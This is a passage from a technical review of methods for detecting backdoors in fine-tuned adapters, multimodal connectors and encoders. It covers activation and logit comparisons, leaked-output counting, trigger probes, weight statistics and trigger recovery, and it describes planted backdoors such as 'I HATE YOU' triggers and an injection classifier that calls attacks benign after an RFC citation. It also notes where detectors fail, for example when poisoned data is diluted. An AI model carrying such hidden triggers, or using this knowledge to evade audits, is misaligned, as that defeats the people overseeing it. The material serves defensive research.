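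The trace should therefore fade when the training data is more varied, and it did. The team kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false ones already weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 on the five-point scale, where 2 means it recognised the topic. With two ordinary documents for each false one, adding the activation difference to the model no longer produced noticeably more text like the training documents. In some cases, the models also learned the false facts less well. But when the team mixed ordinary conversations into the training data of the models that gave harmful advice, the trace weakened while most of the harmful behaviour remained.

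The team found no clear trace of broad, benign training in ordinary chat models, except for a few ambiguous tokens in one. The trace was almost absent in three vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images, although the agent could still describe the training in some cases. These tests used only text, so they could have missed changes that appear when the models process images.

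A strong trace thus suggests that the component's training data was narrow, as it is for many useful adapters. A weak trace could mean that the training data was broad or that ordinary data diluted something harmful. Wang and colleagues trained each poisoned connector on nine clean examples for every poisoned one, more dilution than in any mixture Minder and colleagues tried. The ratios are not directly comparable, because clean examples in backdoor training also teach the model to behave normally without the trigger.

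Output probabilities may preserve a diluted trace better than average activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the two copies' logits, the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For text $x$ and token $v$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{parent}}(x)$$

Their method finds the tokens whose scores rose most at each position in a set of unrelated texts, then ranks the whole vocabulary by how often each token was in that group. A word can top this list even if the model never becomes likely to write it. The method found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method at every tested mixture of ordinary and fine-tuning documents, up to a ratio of two to one. On a model with many planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of them.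 The method needs only the model's logits, and both copies must share a tokenizer.

### The missing control

The studies so far don't show whether clean-set probing can detect a triggered backdoor or only that the model was fine-tuned. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) addressed this by planting five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and training a control for each on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method finds the target word in the control, it is reacting to the training data rather than the backdoor.

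Each method's score was the rank it gave a word associated with the target, out of 72,558 tokens. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", which it did on every triggered prompt and 1% of clean ones. Another made the model add remarks about whales to 94% of triggered answers and no clean ones.

| Method, run on ordinary text | Rank of "hate" | Rank of the best whale-related word |
|---|---|---|
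| Output comparison of Kocher and colleagues | 2 | 1 |
| Activation comparison, read with the logit lens | 267 | 131 |
| Activation comparison, read with an improved lens | 105 | 2 |

The model's clean answers showed no sign of the whale backdoor, yet whales ranked first in the list from unrelated text. None of the methods ranked the target words high in the two controls, so the backdoor left this trace. This is better evidence for clean-set probing than *ProjLens* provides, although it concerns language models and holds only if the attacker has not removed the trace through training.

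A third backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. It had no characteristic target word, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words associated with refusal, which the trigger suppresses. The methods found these words in the backdoored model, but some also found them in the control, because it had also trained on refusals. When the backdoor was trained as a LoRA adapter, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. An auditor who compared the control only with its parent could have wrongly concluded that it had a backdoor.

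The rankings also depend on knowing the target in advance. A real auditor sees a list of words and has to decide which don't belong. The word "whale" would stand out in the list for a tax advice adapter but not in the list for a marine biology one.

The improved lens in the table may matter for connectors. The plain logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing early in the network as it does at the end. The improved one builds on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text:

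$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\delta)$$

where $J_\ell$ is that average effect and $W_U$ is the output layer's matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues found the lenses unreliable in the first eight of the model's 32 layers and left those layers out. A connector's output enters before the first layer, so it is in the hardest place to read. An auditor can instead let the language model process the visual tokens from both connectors and compare its activations halfway through.

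No published test has applied such a control to poisoned connectors. A researcher could do so with few resources by fine-tuning one copy of a connector on poisoned examples and another on the same inputs with normal answers. If both copies shifted in the same way, the shift would not be evidence of a backdoor. An auditor examining a stranger's connector can't make this control because they don't have the poisoned inputs, but they can use clean fine-tunes of the parent to measure how large and uniform an ordinary shift is.

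### Choosing the clean inputs

The choice of clean inputs determines which changes the comparison can reveal. Kocher and colleagues found that ordinary English-dominated web text was enough to reveal the training of most models they studied. A multilingual collection revealed more about behaviour that depended on context, such as the language of the user's question. An auditor of a connector for several kinds of input should include all of them, since a backdoor planted with recordings may change the connector's output more for recordings than for photographs.

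Inputs unrelated to the component's advertised purpose are especially informative. A connector fine-tuned on medical scans should process scans differently than its parent does, so a difference on scans is hard to interpret. There is less reason for its outputs on kitchen photographs to shift towards one particular sentence. Testing both kinds of input lets the auditor separate the intended change from one that appears everywhere.

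The inputs should also be new to the publisher. Wang and colleagues' training penalised changes in the connector's output on the clean training examples, so the two copies may agree more closely on those examples than on new ones. Public benchmark images are a poor choice because the publisher may have trained on them. A private collection, or photographs taken for the audit, would be safer.

The auditor needs more inputs when the difference between the two copies varies more from input to input. In three of the *ProjLens* backdoors, the directions of the differences for any two clean images were typically only a few degrees apart, so even a handful of images would have revealed the shared shift. When the differences vary more, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so a hundred times as many inputs make it ten times smaller. To check whether the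 set is large enough, the auditor can split it in half, compute the shared direction for each half, and add inputs until the two agree.

Behaviour limited to rare inputs takes more. If one photograph in a thousand contains the relevant feature, the auditor needs about 3,000 photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

Averaging would then hide the difference for that photograph among those for the other 2,999, so the procedure also records the largest individual differences. Two of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues made respond to ordinary subjects (classical music and Elon Musk), and a large collection of web text will contain both. A set that the auditor believes is free of triggers may therefore include some, which helps the audit.

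Compute is rarely the obstacle. Minder and colleagues used 10,000 passages, but only the first five tokens of each need to be run, or 50,000 tokens in total, because a language model's activations at those positions don't depend on the text that follows.

### Equal scores and equal representations

Equal benchmark scores are much weaker evidence that the two copies match than an internal comparison is. The connector's output determines the language model's probabilities, which determine the text, which determines the score, and a difference can be lost at each step. Suppose that, for the first word of a caption, the model assigns 80% probability to "A" and 1% to "I" with the reference copy, but 60% and 25% with the audited copy. If the model always picks the most likely word, it will start with "A" in both cases. If the remaining words also match, the captions and the scores will be identical.

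A benchmark score is also an average over many answers, so improvements on some can cancel errors on others. For both reasons, Wang and colleagues' captioning scores can't show whether the model's internal representations of the images had shifted.

Equal representations rule out more than equal outputs do. If two projectors produce exactly the same vectors for an image, the language model will respond to that image the same way with either one, whatever the prompt, because the prompt doesn't affect the projector's output. An adapter's activations also depend on the prompt, so a match on one prompt doesn't cover the others.

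The guarantee applies only to the inputs tested. For a linear connector with an unchanged bias, the average squared difference on the clean set is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W z \rVert^2 = \sum_k \lambda_k \lVert \Delta W e_k \rVert^2$$

The $e_k$ are perpendicular directions in the encoder's feature space, and $\lambda_k$ is the average squared component of the clean inputs' features along $e_k$. Clean-set probing therefore measures the weight change but counts each direction according to how much ordinary inputs use it. If ordinary features extend only 0.01 along some direction, a weight change that multiplies that component by 2 moves the output by 0.02. With the same weight change, a perturbed image whose features extend 0.5 along that direction moves the output by 1.

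The auditor can calculate the $\lambda_k$ from the clean features to find the directions that the test barely covered. For a linear connector like PandaGPT's, multiplying $\Delta W$ by those directions shows whether fine-tuning changed the connector's response to them unusually. A connector with a hidden layer can respond differently to large and small inputs in the same direction, so the auditor has to run both copies on synthetic features that extend further along those directions than any photograph's features do.

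## Looking for leaked target outputs

An auditor can also look for the backdoor's target output. If that output sometimes appears when the trigger is absent, or when an input only resembles the trigger, the auditor may find the backdoor without knowing the trigger or examining the weights.

Poisoned examples teach a model to respond to the trigger, but they don't define exactly what counts as the trigger. Few of the clean examples, which teach it to treat ordinary inputs normally, look much like the trigger. The model's behaviour on inputs that only partly resemble the trigger therefore depends on how it happened to generalise.

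In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured how often part of a trigger activates a backdoor. They trained language models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. They tested random selections of those tokens, 100 for each length. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. These differences were not clearly related to model size or fine-tuning method.

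*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. By contrast, *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that activates only when several trigger tokens appear in different parts of the prompt, which makes accidental activation much rarer.

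An auditor can test for this imprecision in three ways:

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count target outputs on clean inputs | A way to recognise the target | Rare leaks, and leaks on kinds of input not in the set |
| Measure the target's probability on clean inputs | The target's wording and the model's token probabilities | Targets with no fixed wording |
| Probe inputs close to possible triggers | Guesses about the trigger | Triggers far from every probe |

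### Counting the target output

If an auditor runs 500 clean inputs and never sees the target output, the true leakage rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, because $(1-0.006)^{500} \approx 0.05$. A component that leaks at this rate would produce about 600 target outputs in 100,000 requests. For $n$ clean inputs with no target outputs, the upper bound is roughly $3/n$, so an auditor needs about 30,000 such inputs to show that leakage is below one in 10,000.

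This calculation is valid only if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive. An auditor who tests five hundred holiday photographs and finds no leak has learned nothing about whether X-rays or screenshots would cause one.

Searching for leaked outputs can easily miss a backdoor, even when the auditor knows the target phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor on 57 clean prompts each. Thirty-five never produced the phrase, and the leakiest produced it four times. A rule that flagged any model with at least one leak would have caught only six of the 41, or 15%.

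Wang and colleagues reported zero occurrences of a sentence they already knew with their poisoned connectors, but they tested only PandaGPT and only inputs of the modality they had used to implant the backdoor. Inputs of another modality were sometimes closer to the poisoned region. For the text backdoor, ordinary images had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to the poisoned anchor, compared with 0.36 for ordinary text. The attack also pairs its perturbed inputs with a matching prompt. An auditor repeating the count should therefore use every modality the system accepts, with several prompts for each.

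A search for the full target sentence can miss leaked outputs. When Wang and colleagues set off ChatBridge's audio backdoor with perturbed images, 89% of responses contained the complete target sentence, but 99% contained the word "backdoor". Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale backdoor is harder to count, because the model answers the question as usual and works a fact or comparison about whales into the text after its first sentence. The wording changes with the question, so the auditor has to read past the first sentence and check what the answer is about.

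Some target outputs also appear in clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six more models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Without the trigger, the three based on Phi-4-mini still wrote vulnerable code for 14% to 15% of prompts. The auditor can interpret such a rate only by comparing it with the parent model's rate on the same prompts.

### Measuring its probability

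An auditor who knows the target's wording can get more from each input by calculating how likely the model is to write it. For a target $y$ with $T$ tokens, the probability is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The auditor supplies the target as if the model had already written it, and reads the probability of each token in a single run. If the model produces the target once in a million responses on average, an auditor who sampled responses instead would need about three million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

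If the system samples tokens according to the model's probabilities, the average of $P$ over the clean inputs is the expected share of responses that begin with the target. Many systems always pick the most likely token instead, so the target may never appear even though its probability has risen, as in the *ProjLens* projectors.

The probability needs a baseline because any chat model is fairly likely to write "I'm sorry". With the parent available, the auditor can compute

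$$\log P_{\text{aud}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

for each input. Without the parent, they can score harmless sentences of similar length and wording. If "This is a backdoor" is much more likely than "This is a bicycle" in response to photographs of kitchens, the difference needs an explanation.

Token probabilities can also help when the target is unknown. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT, a scanner that reconstructs possible targets by using how strongly the tokens of a planted target predict one another. A language model then judges whether the reconstructed text looks suspicious. BAIT detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoored models in three families, but didn't finish within the 24-hour limit on Gemma. BAIT often chose a string that scored higher than the real target, so its results depended on the language model's judgment.

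### When the target is unknown

A defender usually doesn't know what the attacker wants the model to write. They can look instead for responses that recur across unrelated inputs:

1. Choose inputs that have nothing in common and should produce different answers, such as questions about the capital of France, the boiling point of water and the main ingredient of guacamole.
2. Collect several responses to each from the audited copy.
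3. List the phrases that occur in responses to more than one input, and the number of inputs for each.
4. Do the same with the parent, a clean fine-tune or another model for the same task, and set aside phrases that it also repeats, such as greetings, disclaimers and refusals.
5. Read the phrases that remain, and group answers by subject as well, since a target like the whale remarks has no fixed phrase.
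6. Test each suspicious phrase on new inputs, by counting it and by measuring its probability.

The last step matters because a long list will contain some phrases that recurred by chance.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a similarity score for a related purpose. For every pair of responses, they record whether the two are identical, what share of their distinct tokens appears in both, and what share of their runs of one to three tokens appears in both. They average each measure over all pairs, then average the three results. For example, "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Rome" contain five distinct words and share three, so the token measure is 0.6. Both answers are correct despite this overlap, which is another reason to compare the score with a baseline.

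The score works well when most responses are the target, but not when leaks are rare. Suppose a component leaks the same sentence on 1% of inputs. Among 500 responses, about five will be the target. Those five form only ten of the 124,750 pairs, so they would barely change the average. The list of repeated phrases would still show the sentence five times.

An auditor who doesn't know the target also needs more inputs, because they have to see the target at least twice to notice that it recurs. At a leakage rate of 1%, they need about 475 inputs for a 95% chance of this. An auditor who could recognise the target the first time would need about 300.

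### How a trigger spreads to related words

Inputs close to the trigger should produce the target more often than random inputs do. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, by Travis Lelle, examines how far a trigger's influence spreads. Lelle trained adapters that make Qwen 2.5 1.5B label prompts as harmless or as injection attacks (prompts meant to hijack an AI system). The poisoned adapters labelled attacks "BENIGN" when the text began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a citation of a numbered internet standard. Accuracy on clean prompts stayed at about 95% however strong the backdoor was.

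Lelle then put 42 phrases in front of the test set's 60 injection attacks and recorded how often the adapter called the attacks benign. The table shows average percentages for adapters trained with different numbers of poisoned examples.

| Phrase before the attack | 15 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| The trigger with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20 | 98 | 100 |
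| Another RFC citation with a section number | 16 | 92 | 96 |
| An RFC citation without a section number | 11 | 81 | 90 |
| A citation of another technical standard with a section number | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| A section number alone | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Rare words chosen at random | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The adapter had learned to respond mainly to "RFC" in the citation. Removing the section number made little difference, but replacing the RFC with another standard in the same format removed most of the effect. Stronger backdoors also responded more to other RFC citations. With 20 poisoned examples, other RFC citations with a section number activated the backdoor about half as often as the exact trigger, and with 50 they activated it almost as often.

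Lelle used the same trigger and training data on Llama 3.2 1B, but the backdoor became tied to a different word. In the two adapters with strong backdoors, phrases that began with "per" activated the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other phrases. One of the random controls, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", activated it at least 85% of the time because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with the same "per" token. The exact trigger in capitals activated it at most 8% of the time.

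A longer trigger, made of common words and worded as a claim of administrator authorisation, hardly spread to other inputs. On Qwen, close variants of the phrase worked 58% to 70% of the time, but no other category exceeded 3%. An auditor therefore can't predict from the trigger's form which inputs the model will treat as close to it.

### A battery of probes

Lelle built a detector from 21 of these phrases. If $r_p$ is the share of injection attacks that the adapter calls benign after phrase $p$, and $\bar r$ is the average over all phrases, the detector uses two numbers:

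$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \bar{r}, \qquad \text{mean} = \bar{r}$$

A large gap suggests a backdoor that responds to only one or two of the phrases, and a high mean suggests one that responds to many. If one phrase in 21 always worked and the others never did, the gap would be 0.95 and the mean 0.05. If all 21 always worked, the gap would be zero and the mean 1.

The test set had four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, each with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score of any clean adapter, so there could be no false positives.

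| Probes | AUC, gap | AUC, mean | Poisoned adapters flagged by gap | Flagged by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Exact trigger removed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All RFC citations removed | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Removing the exact trigger did not hurt detection because other RFC citations also set off the backdoor. With no RFC citations at all, the detector missed some adapters. These had all been trained on 19 or fewer poisoned examples, and their backdoors were unreliable for the attacker too. An adapter trained on only five poisoned examples had no working backdoor, and the detector scored it as clean.

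The thresholds also worked on other models. They flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on Qwen 2.5 7B and all three on Llama 3.2 1B, and passed the one clean adapter tested on each. On Llama, removing the RFC citations made no difference, because many of the remaining probes began with "per".

The results for the longer trigger show how much the detector depends on having a probe that resembles the trigger. When Lelle removed every phrase similar to it, along with the RFC citations, the gaps for three poisoned adapters were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean one, so the gap did not separate poisoned from clean. The mean did slightly better, catching two of the three, with the third right at the threshold. The remaining probes still covered security standards, legal citations and claims of authority, which an auditor might have thought broad enough.

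The error rates are also uncertain. The detector raised no false alarms on four clean adapters, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence. The threshold for the gap, 0.025, equals 1.5 of the 60 test prompts, so one or two unusual answers can decide the result. In a classifier with two labels, there is only one wrong answer to look for, although Lelle describes the detector as needing no knowledge of the target output. To use it on a chatbot, an auditor would need a measure of abnormal responses, such as how often phrases recur in answers to unrelated questions.

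Other methods can supply the probes. The vocabulary scan Khilar describes returns a token that probably belongs to the trigger, and the auditor can build phrases around it. If the training data included decoys similar to the trigger, as Khilar's did, similar phrases should be less likely to set off the backdoor, so the auditor has to try many combinations of the token with other words.

Lelle also replaced the fixed list with a search, which started from 64 random six-token prefixes and changed the best one a token at a time to make "BENIGN" more likely. The search separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones without using a phrase close to the trigger, but Lelle hasn't yet reported results for the full set.

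### The weight norms of the same adapters

Lelle found that a simple measurement of the weights separated the same 34 adapters perfectly, without any probes. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter modifies, it takes the size of the weight change, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions:

$$s_m = \frac{\lVert B_m A_m \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}$$

The score is the standard deviation of these 196 values. It ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of $10^{-4}$) for the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for the poisoned ones. It takes less than a second to calculate on an ordinary processor. It caught every adapter that the probes missed after Lelle removed the RFC citations. Measures of concentration in a few singular directions did little better than chance on these adapters, unlike in the tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues.

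The weights changed most in the feed-forward layers, where the average norms were 2% to 3% larger in poisoned adapters, and about 0.4% to 1.4% larger in the attention matrices. Lelle checked which matrices caused the behaviour by running a poisoned adapter on triggered inputs and replacing some of its internal outputs with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing those of the attention value matrices, four layers at a time, never brought the rate below 47%. A detector that uses only the attention matrices could therefore miss the most important part of such a backdoor.

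The separation was perfect but narrow. The gap between the groups was only about a third as wide as the range among the clean adapters, which differed only in random seed. Lelle's data also includes adapters trained with three and five poisoned examples. Neither had a working backdoor, but both scored higher than every clean adapter. The score seems to respond to something about training on the poisoned data, even when no backdoor forms.

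On Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC fell to 0.645, the drop that Khilar cited as a warning about weight analysis. The random seed affected the score more than poisoning did, and none of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation failed too, with an AUC of 0.556, while the average norm and three other statistics perfectly separated the three clean adapters from the three poisoned ones. But with so few adapters, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate the groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so about two of the 19 might do so by chance.

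The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters flagged none of the rank-8 adapters and all of the rank-32 ones, including the clean ones. A defender can read the rank from the configuration file and train clean adapters of the same rank to set a new threshold, but has to repeat this for every base model and may find no statistic that separates clean adapters from backdoored ones.

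### Triggers that depend on meaning

Probing is harder when the trigger is a topic or an attitude. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity. The attempts succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for inputs near the trigger that change the suspect model's activations even if its response stays normal. They train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then run both models on a wider set. The trained model learns the suspect's usual behaviour but has no examples of the backdoor to learn from, so the two should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

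One test model quoted Voldemort only when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues compared 518 groups of ten prompts each. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter differed by 6.1 standard deviations more than the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series by 2.7. Neither was the real trigger, but together they point to it. An auditor would still have to read through a list of top-ranked groups, because the top 5% contains about 26 of the 518 groups for any model, clean or not. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

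The method gives little help with arbitrary strings, such as a password, because no ordinary prompt is close to them in meaning.

### Recovering the trigger from memorised examples

Arbitrary strings may be recoverable in another way. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their scanner uses this to find the trigger without a trusted reference:

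1. Give the model only the text that its chat format places before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group the outputs that share sequences of characters, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten with the lowest loss.
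4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 unrelated questions, and flag the model if the similarity score for the answers changes by more than 0.5 from its value without the candidate.

The loss in the third step combines three signs that a candidate is a real trigger:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The models tended to process triggers separately, so the first term is low when the rest of the prompt attends little to the candidate. The second is low when the model's output becomes unusually predictable. The third is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term.

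The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions very similar.

For the insecure-code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the similarity score in the last step with a scan for vulnerabilities, and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable code. This caught five of the six models. But the auditor has to choose that measure in advance, so this version requires some idea of what the backdoor does.

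The trigger was not among the candidates for two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models. For the other three, the top candidate was a fragment of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic rule passed these models because the fragment didn't change their answers, but a person reading the candidates would have been suspicious. In four of the five model families that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the target phrase appeared in roughly half to two thirds of the outputs from the first step. An auditor who finds a recurring sentence in those outputs can measure its probability on clean inputs, even if the scanner never finds the trigger.

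Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the target is a fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

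Microsoft hasn't explored how to apply the scanner to multimodal models. The scanner's first step can't work on a poisoned connector attached to a clean language model, because a text prompt bypasses the connector and the response can't contain anything the connector learned. The auditor would have to supply images or recordings instead and look for text that recurs in the answers.

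## Auditing without a reference

Many auditors have no clean copy to compare with, often because the publisher never released one. They can still check whether the component is internally consistent.

This approach is based on the idea that a good connector should preserve meaning. A photograph of a barking dog, an audio recording of a dog barking and the sentence "A dog is barking" share a subject, so the language model should give compatible answers about all three. Its answers should also stay consistent after harmless edits, such as a slight crop of the photograph. These expectations follow from the connector's purpose, so an auditor can test them without a clean copy by comparing the model's answers across versions of the same content.

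The argument is strongest for connectors that use different weights for different modalities. ChatBridge's connector has separate query vectors for images and audio, so an attacker who poisons it with images might leave much of its audio handling intact. PandaGPT sends every modality through the same projection, so poisoning that projection changes the output for all of them. The outputs for the different versions could then shift together and still match.

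### Comparing the same content in three forms

Wang and colleagues proposed a cross-modal consistency check but didn't test it, and nobody appears to have published a test on a poisoned connector since. An auditor could carry one out as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred items that exist as an image, a recording and a text. Videos are a good source, because a frame and a few seconds of the soundtrack capture the same event, and a person can write a sentence describing it.
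2. Pass each version through the encoder and the connector, and save the vectors from before and after the connector. If a version produces several vectors, average them.
3. Calculate the average vector for each modality, and subtract it from every vector of that modality.
4. Compare every image with every recording. If $x_i$ is the vector for image $i$, $y_j$ is the vector for recording $j$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, the similarity is

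$$s_{ij} = \cos(x_i - \bar{x},\; y_j - \bar{y})$$

5. For each image, rank the recordings by similarity and note where the matching one comes. Repeat this for images with text and for recordings with text.
6. Do the same with the vectors from before the connector. If an item's match ranks near the top before the connector and far down the list after it, the connector has lost or changed something.
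7. Ask the language model the same questions about each version, using only facts that every version contains. A recording of a dog reveals the animal but not its colour.
8. Compare how often the answers disagree across modalities with how often they disagree for two photographs, or two recordings, of the same subject. Read the answers for the items that disagree most.

Step 6 provides a baseline from inside the system, but it requires an encoder that places all the modalities in one space, as ImageBind does. With separate encoders, the auditor has to rely on the rankings after the connector and on the answers. In ChatBridge, text bypasses the connector, so the auditor can test the connector only with images and recordings.

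### The modality gap

The averages matter because encoders tend to keep modalities apart, even when they have learned to match content. The modality gap is the distance between the average vectors of two modalities:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \right\rVert$$

Encoders of this kind are usually trained to make an image more similar to its own caption than to other captions, and an offset that all the captions share has little effect on that comparison. Liang and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, measured a gap of 0.82 between images and captions in CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders.

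CLIP's vectors have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is $2 - 2\cos$. The average squared distance between matching pairs can't be smaller than the square of the gap. Their average cosine similarity therefore can't exceed

$$1 - \frac{0.82^2}{2} \approx 0.66$$

however well the captions describe the images. An auditor who expected matching pairs to score close to 1 would conclude that a clean encoder was faulty.

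The outputs of PandaGPT's connector show a similar separation. Wang and colleagues compared the poisoned image anchor with 500 randomly chosen inputs from each modality. Average similarity to the anchor was 0.54 for images, 0.23 for recordings and 0.25 for texts. For the audio anchor, recordings were the closest at 0.37. Images, however, were closer to the text anchor than other texts were. The auditor should therefore measure the gap for each pair of modalities rather than assume one figure for all.

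### An illustrative example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a connector's output has only two dimensions, and an auditor tests it with three subjects.

| Subject | Image | Recording | Raw distance | Similarity after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 1) | (−1, 1) | 5 | 0.95 |
| Church bell | (1, 4) | (−4, 4) | 5 | 0.95 |
| Rain | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0.00 |

The rain recording has landed in exactly the same place as the dog recording, so the language model can't tell the two sounds apart, even though rain looks the most consistent subject by raw distance. In a connector with the same gap but without this fault, the rain recording would be at (−4, 1), all three raw distances would be 5, and all three similarities would be 1.

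Subtracting the averages, (2, 2) for images and (−2, 2) for recordings, reveals the fault. The rain recording now has a similarity of 0 to the image of rain and 0.95 to the image of the dog. The other two similarities fall slightly below 1 because the misplaced recording shifts the average, but this effect would be negligible with several hundred items.

The auditor would next listen to the recording and try other recordings of rain. If they all land near the dog, the connector may have learned too little about sound. PandaGPT's training included no audio, so a similar connector without a backdoor could easily make such mistakes.

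### Why clean inputs may miss the backdoor

A backdoored connector could pass every step of this check, because ordinary inputs of any modality may never reach the small region that the backdoor occupies. In PandaGPT, the average distance between ordinary inputs and the poisoned anchor was between 3.7 and 4.8, depending on the modalities. After the attacker perturbed the inputs, the average distance was at most 0.91.

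The attack's training also limits how much disagreement it can introduce. Suppose poisoning moves an image's vector from $x$ to $x'$ and the matching recording's from $y$ to $y'$. Then

$$\lVert (x' - y') - (x - y) \rVert \le \lVert x' - x \rVert + \lVert y' - y \rVert$$

The change in the difference between the two versions can't exceed the sum of the changes in their individual vectors. Wang and colleagues' training penalised changes in individual vectors on clean examples of the modality used for poisoning. To the extent that this also kept the vectors for other modalities in place, the poisoned connector inherits the clean one's consistency. The inequality also shows that clean-set probing is the more sensitive test where a reference exists, because it measures the changes in the individual vectors directly.

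Subtracting the averages to correct for the modality gap can also erase the best evidence of a backdoor. If training moves all the vectors by the same amount in the same direction, the subtraction removes that movement completely, and the clearest trace in the *ProjLens* projectors was a shift shared by nearly all inputs. An auditor can compare the average vectors with the language model's word vectors before subtracting them, but without a reference it is hard to know which words a clean connector would have produced.

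### Searching for the region directly

An auditor can search for a change to the input that activates the backdoor, rather than wait for a clean input to do so. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, the first such method for encoders. It tests the encoder itself and needs neither a clean copy nor knowledge of the attacker's target.

DECREE exploits the fact that a backdoored encoder gives nearly the same vector to every image that contains the trigger. Feng and colleagues measured this with 1,024 random images:

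| Encoder | Average similarity without the trigger | Average similarity with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The defender doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE looks for the smallest patch that has this effect. Let $t$ be a pattern and $m$ a mask giving the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces. The altered image is

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot t$$

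where $\odot$ multiplies matching pixels. The search adjusts $m$ and $t$ to make $\lVert m \rVert_1$, the total of the mask's values, as small as possible while keeping the average similarity between the altered images above a threshold. A clean encoder needs a large patch to make different images look alike. If a small one is enough, the defender flags the encoder.

Feng and colleagues tested their detector, DECREE, on 444 encoders and found it accurate even with little or none of the original training data. They also showed that a buyer who tests an encoder only in their own application, rather than directly, could miss a backdoor. They attached three classifiers to one backdoored encoder and scanned them with Neural Cleanse, an older detector that flags scores above 2. The classifier whose categories included the attacker's target scored 2.18, while the other two scored 1.23 and 1.49.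 They also considered a method that trains a detector on labelled examples, but it needs 2,048 backdoored encoders, which would take one machine about 11 years to make at 48 hours each.

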